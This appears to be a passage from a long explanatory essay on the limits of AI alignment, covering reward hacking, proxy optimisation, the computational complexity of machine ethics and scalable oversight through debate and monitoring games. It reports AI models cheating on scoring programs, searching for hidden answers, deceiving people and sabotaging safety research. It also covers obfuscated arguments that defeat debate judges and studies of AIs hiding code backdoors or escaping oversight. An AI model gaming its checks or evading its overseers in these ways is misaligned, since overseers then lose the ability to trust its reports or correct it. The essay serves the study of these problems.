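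More recently, researchers have caught capable models cheating on purpose. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program but wrote one that found the answer the scoring program had already calculated. When METR asked o3 whether this approach followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change that rate.

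These failures have little to do with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The model could identify what people wanted, but its training had apparently rewarded something else.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested recent coding models on problems from large software projects, in an environment with the answers carefully removed. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Honest programmers also run some of the searches that the paper counts as cheating, such as listing installed packages, so the results may overstate how often the models cheat.

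Other tests show large differences between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models that had cheated once in a series of games were more likely to cheat again, but two of the five models never cheated in that setting.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that more capable models cheated less in *SpecBench* (2026), a test with long software projects, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. This variation suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on training and task. A rate of zero is encouraging, but testers can miss clever cheating, and a model that behaves well on easy tasks may cheat on harder ones.

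Learning to cheat can also make a model misbehave in other ways. Rogero describes Anthropic experiments in which models that learned to hack rewards became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that hacking was allowed reduced this effect, probably because they no longer learned to hack against instructions.

### Optimising less, and correcting the target

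Großmann cites the work of Skalse, Gao and their colleagues as evidence that training cannot guarantee an aligned system, because every training method relies on imperfect proxies. One reply is to drop the premise that the system optimises its proxy as hard as it can. Jessica Taylor proposed such a system, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the top-scoring share q of them, rather than choosing the action with the highest score.

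This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantiliser that uses the top 1% does so at most once in 10,000. This limit is much firmer than the one a KL penalty gives. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, training made the extreme answers ten million times as likely at almost no penalty, whereas this quantiliser could make them at most a hundred times as likely. But it needs a safe starting distribution, and it won't find a brilliant plan that no ordinary person would try. Its risk also adds up over many choices.

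A KL penalty removes a different assumption, that the system can move arbitrarily far from its original behaviour. It protects well if the errors are light-tailed and independent, but otherwise it may not.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead remove the premises that the system can change the missing goods and that the proxy never changes. If the system leaves every missing good unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when people's well-being does. But it is difficult to know everything the system should leave alone. People can also update the proxy regularly so that it always covers the goods that matter most at the time. The farm's managers could add soil quality to the proxy once the soil begins to deteriorate.

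Updating the proxy improves the outcome at every step if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the system may waste resources, the best guaranteed outcome in this model comes from switching it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of one good for a tiny gain in another. People must also remain able to make the updates. If the system keeps the goods missing from the proxy fixed between updates and people choose each new proxy well, the process leads to the best possible outcome in this model.

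A system that is uncertain about its objective does not treat its proxy as definitive, so arguments that rely on that premise do not apply to it. If a system managing a farm gives some weight to the possibility that people care about soil, it has a reason to ask before ruining it. This fails if none of the possibilities it considers includes soil. The system also needs normative assumptions, because it cannot infer from human behaviour alone, however much it observes, whether people want healthy soil or the opposite.

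None of the theorems rules out a good enough proxy. In Gao and colleagues' curves, moderate optimisation raised the true score above its starting value, and developers could have stopped near the peak. Some targets can even be optimised without limit and not be distorted. If the task is to find a formal proof of a given statement, passing a correct proof checker is the target itself, so further optimisation can't distort it.

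Finding the peak is harder when the target is something like good advice, because developers need a measure of the true score that the system has not learned to exploit. They can keep some tests out of training or have people check a sample of the results, as long as those people can still judge them. How close the system must stay to the peak depends on its use. If a film recommender is optimised past the peak, developers can correct it the following week, but a system that controls a power station may do irreversible damage before anyone notices that the true score has begun to fall.

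## Could one moral engine work out the right action in every case?

Suppose people agreed on the correct moral theory and developers built it into a system without distortion. To be a moral engine, the system would still have to work out what the theory requires in any situation it was given, in time to act.

### Choosing among sixty aid projects

A charity wants to fund the set of projects that does the most good. It could judge them one by one if they didn't affect one another, but they do. Two clinics in the same town share many patients, and a stock of vaccines is useless without refrigerators. In the worst case, the charity has to compare every possible set. There are $2^n$ sets of n projects, because each project is either in or out. At a billion sets per second, the comparison takes:

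| Projects | Possible sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 60 | about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ | about 37 years |
| 100 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | about 40 trillion years |

In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) introduces the same problem with a salad bar where some good ingredients taste terrible together. Stenseke gives 37 billion years for sixty ingredients at this speed, but the correct figure is 37 years. A thousand computers would finish the calculation for sixty projects in two weeks, but ten more projects would bring the time back to about 37 years.

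This calculation assumes that the benefits of different sets follow no pattern. Suppose instead that the sixty projects are spread over twelve regions, five in each, and that projects interact only within a region. If each region has its own budget, the charity can find the best set for each one separately, which takes at most 12 × 32 = 384 comparisons.

Without such a pattern, the charity can settle for an approximation. If it can afford thirty of the sixty projects, comparing every set of thirty would take almost four years. With a greedy method, the charity first picks the project that does the most good alone, then repeatedly adds the one that increases the total benefit most, until it has thirty. This takes only 1,365 comparisons. If no project does harm, and each adds less good as the charity funds more of the others, this method achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible benefit.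 For example, if the best set would save 1,000 lives, the greedy one saves at least 632.

The guarantee no longer holds when the value of each project depends on the others. If vaccines and refrigerators are each worth nothing without the other, a method that adds one project at a time may never choose either.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory they take. Five of its classes matter here:

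| Class | What it contains | A moral example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Would I accept this action if someone did it to me? |
| NP | Questions where people can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Is there a set of projects within the budget that saves 1,000 lives? |
| PPAD | Certain search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find | Find strategies for a group such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone |
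| PSPACE | Questions that take a polynomial amount of memory, however long they run | Can a rescue robot reach everyone by some sequence of moves? |
| EXPTIME | Questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time | Are these rules about what each action must bring about consistent? |

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. NP-hard problems have none if P and NP are different, which Stenseke assumes.

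*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to moral theories. Reynolds compared hedonism, which judges actions by pleasure, with consequentialism, which judges them by their outcomes, and deontology, which judges them by whether they follow duties. Hedonism took the least computation, and the other two were equally complex. *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (Brundage, 2014) discussed the limits of moral machines less formally.

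Later results do not all agree with Reynolds. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that Reynolds found both consequentialism and deontology to need exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with a later analysis of action plans, in which checking a plan against duties took only linear time, while utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, was PSPACE-complete. The results probably differ because the two analyses turned the theories into different computing problems. Checking a plan against a list of forbidden acts is much faster than working out which acts belong on the list.

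### What each theory requires a machine to compute

Stenseke's analysis covers consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A consequentialist machine has to predict outcomes and choose the best. If it already knows the outcome of each single action, it only has to check each action once. Checking combinations of actions takes exponential time, as with the aid projects, and takes even longer when the order of actions matters. Four actions form 15 sets but 64 ordered plans, and the number of ordered plans for n actions grows about as fast as n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

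Uncertainty adds another difficulty. Stenseke uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities, to model a runaway trolley. Its eight yes-or-no variables include whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed, and whether the trolley is heading for five people or one. A computer can quickly calculate the probability of a collision if the variables form a simple chain, but for arbitrary networks, calculating or approximating such a probability is NP-hard.

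Choosing a long series of actions is harder still when the machine sees only part of the situation. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete over a fixed number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited future. The second result is a problem for a theory that counts consequences for ever. An algorithm can get as close as one likes to the best value if each year counts slightly less than the one before, because it can then ignore the very distant future. But many philosophers think that future people should count as much as present ones.

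Deontology seems better suited to computers because looking up a stored rule takes almost no time, though someone still has to know which rule applies and whether it is a good one. Stenseke considers several versions of the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. In the simplest version, an agent compares each action with its own preferences, which takes 200 checks for ten actions and twenty preferences. However, a judge who followed this rule could never send anyone to prison. Considering the preferences of 1,000 affected people takes 200,000 checks, which is still easy for a computer if someone knows all those preferences.

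The problem becomes much harder when the right rule depends on what others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players, and finding or even approximating the one with the highest total benefit is NP-hard. Agents may also have to predict one another's predictions. An agent that considers four models of the other person at each of four levels of "she thinks that I think" has to solve 256 planning problems, and planning problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete.

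Shared signals can make coordination easier. Drivers at a crossroads don't need to predict one another if they all follow the traffic lights. Finding some arrangement like this takes polynomial time, although finding the best one is NP-hard in many large games. Stenseke suggests designing institutions in which good behaviour is easy to work out, so that agents don't have to calculate it for themselves.

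Virtue ethics is about character, and Stenseke analyses only one part of it, the ability to learn from experience. Suppose a machine has to learn which acts are courageous from labelled examples, and one of a million candidate rules is exactly right. To have a 95% chance of finding a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time, it needs about

$$\frac{1}{0.05}\ln\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.05} \approx 340$$

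examples, drawn at random from the cases it will face. This is surprisingly few, but finding a rule that fits them can take a lot of computation. If some labels are wrong, even finding the best rule of a simple kind, one that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, is NP-hard.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, where "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem of these kinds. Stenseke argues that real moral problems contain at least as much information as the simplified ones in the analysis. That may be true, but the theorems cover every possible network and game, and the ones that a hospital or charity faces may be among the easy ones.

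### A drone that might never decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines cannot be moral agents if they infer their moral principles from data. Passamonti's definition requires a moral agent to reach a decision in all circumstances and within the time available.

Passamonti imagines a drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After it locks on to an air base, civilians gather there. If the drone never finishes reassessing the situation, it carries out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" meant to find out in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and points out that the halting problem prevents such a machine from always being right.

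No machine can do this for every possible program, but the drone runs only one. If a neural network of fixed size controls the drone, it will finish computing every decision, even if nobody understands what it has learned. Passamonti says the argument holds for any machine-learning model, but it fails for this very common kind.

The comparison with people is no more convincing. Passamonti writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but people sometimes freeze in emergencies, and nobody can prove in advance that a particular operator won't. If the brain works by computation, the halting problem applies to people as much as to machines. If it doesn't, Passamonti would still have to show that whatever else the brain does guarantees a decision.

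A deadline, like the step counter that Melo and colleagues propose, removes the halting problem. Engineers can add a timer that aborts the mission unless the drone confirms the strike within two seconds. But the timer doesn't make the decision right. Aborting is a sensible default for a drone, but a self-driving ambulance that stopped whenever its timer ran out could kill its patient. People have to choose the default beforehand, and that choice is a moral decision.

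Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, looked for limits to the moral behaviour of machines by refining versions of the trolley problem. One can put the halting problem into such a dilemma. Suppose pulling a lever saves five people if a certain program eventually stops, but kills one person for nothing if it runs for ever. No algorithm makes the right choice for every such program. But people have no general method either, and hardly anyone would blame them for guessing wrong.

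### Doing the best one can

Many philosophers think that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Stenseke applies this to computation, proposing that a moral theory should require only what an agent can work out with the time, memory and information it has. On this view, the right action is the best one the agent can feasibly find, so the agent can find it even when the problem is hard.

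Developers could abuse this standard by giving a system too little time and then excusing its mistakes, so it should also specify how much effort a decision deserves. A second may be plenty for recommending a film, but a system that allocates donated organs should use all the time available. Alternatively, people can keep the demanding theory for judging actions without requiring anyone to calculate with it. For example, a consequentialist can judge a habit by its results without predicting the results of every action.

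Rules of thumb can save a lot of computation. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated an agent in ten situations, each with several possible actions whose values ranged from −40 to +40. One algorithm tried every action and then compared all the values each time a situation came up again. Another stored the best action as a rule. Both found the best actions, but the second used a twentieth of the resources. The test favoured rules, because the same situations kept coming back and trying a bad action did no lasting harm.

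A rule can also stop being useful. Stenseke calls the faith that existing rules are good "optimistic conservatism", since people may keep a convention that works tolerably and never discover a better one. A system that mostly follows rules therefore needs a way to detect cases that require more thought.

Limited computing power can even improve behaviour. Suppose two selfish players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and both know which round is the last. Each has a reason to cheat in the last round, because no punishment can follow. Since both expect cheating in that round, they also have a reason to cheat in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count to the last round.

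### What current models do

Language models do not search through every possible plan. They respond to a moral problem with whatever their training has taught them, so it matters how reliably they do it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models on three dilemmas, without assuming that either option was right:

- An agent detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval.
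- A support agent can recommend a more expensive smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer.
- A customer of a financial service asks what data it collects. The agent knows the answer but has instructions to link to the privacy policy unless more detail is necessary.

They wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each version 100 times. They then measured whether rewording changed the choice, whether choices moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, whether the model chose predictably or almost at random, and whether it did the obvious thing in extra versions where everyone involved agreed.

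The models responded sensibly to the stakes. Their choices clearly swung back and forth as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the smart-home plan 96% of the time when it cost slightly more, but only 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension.

The models' choices also changed with the wording, which should not have mattered. In the worst case, rewording changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an option by 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the largest change was above 50 points. A model could also do well on one dilemma and badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall score of 0.99 out of 1 for the chemical leak but 0.21 for the privacy question. On the privacy question, six models often made opposite choices when given the same prompt twice.

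Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not yet the kind of thing to which alignment can meaningfully apply. This goes too far, because a model that chooses at random in a real dilemma still meets a target that permits either option. A high score also does not mean that a model is good. Several smaller models scored well on the chemical leak case by doing what the engineer asked, however high the stakes, unless new information settled the matter.

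The cases where everyone agreed are more worrying, because the right answer was clear. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer only about 72% of the time. In some runs it insisted on disclosing details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

Complexity theory does not explain these failures, since each dilemma had only two options. Three dilemmas are a small sample, and the developers of several of these models have since released stronger ones. But testing a newer model with a single wording could easily miss the problem, because the same model may almost always choose an option under one wording and almost never under another.

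## Can oversight keep up as AI becomes more capable?

People can check an AI system's answer about a privacy policy by reading the policy. Checking is much harder when the system writes a million lines of code or a proof that takes experts months to read. Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker supervisors, whether people or smaller models, to judge the work of more capable systems. If the strong claim is right, every such method fails at some level of capability.

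### Who supervises the supervisor?

An obvious way to check a very capable AI is to use another AI, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it has blind spots where that system can misbehave unnoticed. Avoiding blind spots requires a supervisor as general as the system it checks, which then needs a supervisor too. Adding more supervisors always leaves the last one unchecked.

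Both halves of this dilemma rest on assumptions that developers can avoid. The proof about weak supervisors assumes that they see only the system's outputs, and only on inputs fixed in advance. A driving examiner who always used the same route would have the same weakness, because candidates could learn only that route. But a supervisor can choose inputs at random, just as an examiner can vary the route, and can also read the system's code or require a proof.

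The theorem about strong supervisors assumes that they rewrite their own programs in ways that can make a safe program unsafe. The persistence theorem then implies that no algorithm can predict in general whether they will stay reliable. But a supervisor doesn't have to rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that whatever checks a Turing-complete system must be Turing-complete, and therefore a general AI. But Turing-completeness requires much less than general intelligence, since any ordinary programming language is Turing-complete. A program that checks finished proofs doesn't even need to be Turing-complete, because it always halts. The tower of supervisors can therefore end in a short, fixed program that people have checked themselves, provided that the AI can supply proofs of what they want to know.

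### A cheap method for every level of capability

The forum essay *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* makes a less formal argument that people and AIs may never solve alignment, which it defines as having a cheap, scalable method for aligning AIs of any capability with any goal.

The essay describes a hypothetical AI that wants to make paperclips and needs a faster successor with a different architecture. It can copy most of what it has learned to the successor and inspect the successor's internals, but it can't be sure that the successor will want to make paperclips too. A thorough check would take two days. Meanwhile, 1,193 copies of a rival AI are running on the internet, and several of them are recklessly experimenting with improved successors. The first AI will fall behind for good unless it releases its own successor within two hours.

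One commenter replied that if messy models are too hard to align, nobody should build them. The essay's author answered that messiness is a matter of degree, and that using only models that are easy to interpret takes extra resources. The author thought this overhead might stay above some fixed share of total resources for a very long time. Another commenter expected sparse models, which have far fewer connections, to reduce the overhead because they would be faster and easier to verify.

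Nobody in the discussion estimates the size of the tax, and even a permanent one would not make alignment impossible. Airlines will always have to pay for maintenance, but regulators stop their competitors from saving money by skipping it. The paperclip AI's main problem is that it has rivals and no regulator to restrain them. People also need an alignment method that works for only a few goals, not for every possible goal.

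### Checking what you could not have found

A weaker supervisor can judge a stronger AI's work on many problems, which makes both arguments less convincing. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Solutions to every problem in NP are easy to check in this sense, however much computing power an AI needed to find them.

Asking questions can help when there is no solution to write down. Suppose Ann says that two wines taste different, and Ben can't tell them apart. Ben can pour one at random, out of her sight, and ask her which it is. If she were guessing, her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

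Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The verifier needs only polynomial time and random numbers. Even a prover with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept a false answer.

Shamir's theorem requires a mathematically exact question. But whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which a verifier can consult but can't write as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that if the answer depends on many judgements, and one wrong judgement can change it, the verifier has to check them all. For instance, an AI might hide one ruinous clause among 10,000, and only someone who read every clause could be sure of finding it.

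Chen and colleagues prove that a single prover is still enough when the answer is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. The verifier can then check a sample, while the prover shows that it combined the judgements correctly. If 1% of a million judgements are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The answer is often robust when the question is whether most reviews of a restaurant are favourable, but not when it is whether a contract contains a ruinous clause.

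### How a debate exposes a lie

A second AI could find the ruinous clause and point it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models in a game that works as follows:

1. Two AI agents receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the debate and decides who wins.
4. Training rewards each agent for winning.

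They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, but suppose one agent, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to her total. At least one of them is wrong, and the other agent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After at most 20 rounds only one number is left, so the judge can catch the lie by checking the additions and testing whether that number is prime.

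Longer debates can settle harder questions. A judge H working alone can answer the questions in P, and with one AI to propose solutions it can answer those in NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice can win if

$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall y_2 \dots \; H(q, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots) = 1.$$

This means Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($y_1$), she has a next statement $x_2$, and so on, until the judge decides in her favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle any question in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result holds when the judge has to consult human judgement.

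The judge in a debate needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 to identify the step, one for its result and two for its inputs.

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, argue perfectly and don't cooperate to fool the judge, and that the judge is right about the final point. Irving and colleagues treat the theorem only as an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

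In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. Written debates have had mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate did not make judges more accurate in a 2022 study but did in a 2023 study that asked about the same kind of stories.

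The judge in a debate is far weaker than the debaters but has no fixed blind spot, because each debater can direct the judge's attention to any part of the other's argument. Neither half of the supervisor dilemma therefore describes the judge, although Gumbau Mezquita lists debate among the methods that can't escape the dilemma.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Real models do not have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might run out of time before refuting a lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found rules under which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The rules work only if the models can write out all their reasoning in steps that people could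 check, given enough time. This excludes an AI that recognises a good chess move, as a grandmaster might, but can't explain it.

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, so Alice might give only an outline and expand the parts that Bob challenges. This is quicker but allows a new kind of lie. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test to see that this is false. Alice then divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. No known method can do this in practice on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough. He has to guess, and will usually challenge a true claim.

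Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice divides her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one whose probability she considers too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.
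4. After several rounds, a person judges a claim that is simple enough to check.

Alice earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, apart from a small reward when her answer agrees with his first estimate. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability and still be certain that one is false. Alice doesn't know which one either, so she can't find an estimate that is badly wrong, and her lie earns her almost nothing.

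Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gain from lying, across the questions, negligible at most. Bob needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power. Because the result is an average, Alice could still lie successfully on a rare but important question.

An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims barely change the conclusion. For example, if 60 of 90 trials support a drug, a few flawed trials would not change what the majority found. An argument with a hundred steps is much less stable if a mistake in any step ruins it. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she can lose even when she is right. The method is therefore closer to a sound verifier, which accepts only true claims, than to a complete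 one, which accepts every true claim.

In the proof, each extra claim per round also multiplies Bob's work by about eight, so Alice can divide her argument into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong, and a corrected version from July 2026 uses a different definition of stability. The theorem describes the best strategies in the game, but developers would still need to show that training finds them.

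### The cost of agreeing

Supervisors and AI systems may also start with different beliefs about what they are judging. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi calculates how much N participants, including both people and AIs, must communicate to agree about M objectives. Every pair of them has to reach estimates that differ by at most ε, with high probability. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

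$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

With 100 objectives, 100 participants and an ε of 0.001, this is about ten million bits, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. Computers can send that much in well under a second, but people sharing the work equally would each have to give 100,000 yes-or-no answers, which would take about 139 hours at five seconds per answer.

Nayebi also proves a larger minimum for one class of methods, in which the participants first align their starting beliefs:

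$$M N^2 \left(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\right).$$

D is the number of possible situations, and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. Thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion situations. If supervisors had to discuss every situation, they could not realistically finish.

These theorems concern how much work it takes to reach agreement in the worst case. They do not show that agreement is impossible, and Nayebi also gives algorithms that reach it. The theorems support Nayebi's advice to agree on a short list of values and concentrate on situations where safety is at stake. They matter less for an assistant that serves one person, where N is 2 and most of the billion situations never come up.

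### Guards against Houdinis

How well weaker models oversee stronger ones in practice is a question for experiments. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini. They rated the models in Elo points, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

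$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower therefore wins about 9% of the time. But a model's skill in one game can differ from its general capability, so Engels and colleagues fitted curves relating the two, using a public ranking of chatbots to measure general capability. From these curves, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points higher than the Guard's.

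| Game | What the Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for one side before a weaker judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time. The estimated success rates fall further against even stronger systems.

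Greater capability sometimes helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading a given judge. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did, but this was because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. The results suggest that developers can design oversight so that capability helps the supervisor more than the system it supervises.

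The games are simplified and used models that are now old, and the Houdinis misbehaved because they were told to. Still, success rates of around 10% are a strong argument against relying on methods like these when the gap is large. They do not show that better methods would fail, or that developers have to allow such a gap.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI could also help close the gap by doing alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods and data that would reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The best methods significantly reduced all ten without much loss of general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

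Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design methods for the same tests, and their methods did less well than the agents' methods. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because the researchers had to propose a method in one go. But it shows that AI can already do useful alignment research when a benchmark can measure success.

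Much alignment research has no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. An unnoticed error is worse than an obvious failure, because developers might then release a misaligned system believing it is safe.

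Judging research ideas is one of these harder tasks. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a difference of ten points could be partly luck, but these results give no sign that models' judgement improves as fast as their other abilities.

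*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at choosing concrete approaches. The comparison measures resemblance to human research, though, and an unusual proposal might be better.

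### Does good behaviour carry over?

Supervisors can't check everything, so a lot depends on how a model behaves in cases they never judged. If training a model on cases that people understand also makes it behave well in cases they don't understand, supervisors don't need to be as capable as the model.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found encouraging evidence of this in experiments with older Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

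Other attempts have been less successful. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow training fail to carry over. How far good behaviour spreads seems to depend on what the training teaches, and neither finding shows that it must spread less as models become more capable. But people could still judge the behaviour in those tests. Researchers can test whether training carries over to work that nobody can judge by having people supervise a model on problems too hard for them, then comparing its answers with solutions the supervisors never saw.

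## If perfect guarantees are out of reach, what can be promised instead?

A perfect guarantee of alignment would be a proof that covers every possible design in every situation. Engineers have no such proof for bridges, but they have made bridges much safer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

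Several weaker kinds of assurance are available for AI, and each gives up part of the ideal:

| Assurance | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for a limited domain | A drone stays inside a fence as long as the wind is below a stated speed | Covering every situation |
| System built from proven parts | A program consists only of components that provably finish, as Melo and colleagues propose | Covering every design |
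| Probability bound | A sensor fails at most once in a million hours | Certainty |
| Safety case | The operator of a reactor argues that it is safe enough to run | Proof |

Training on human feedback provides none of these by itself, since, as Agarwal notes, it comes with no guarantee of soundness.

Limiting a system's domain can also limit its abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on turning part of what a model has learned into verified code. A physicist can usually write down how to steer a rocket, but not how they recognise their own mother. Some of a model's skills may be equally hard to turn into verifiable code.

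A probability bound from tests holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a good test record might no longer apply. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, have studied bounds that a guardrail would recalculate for each action.

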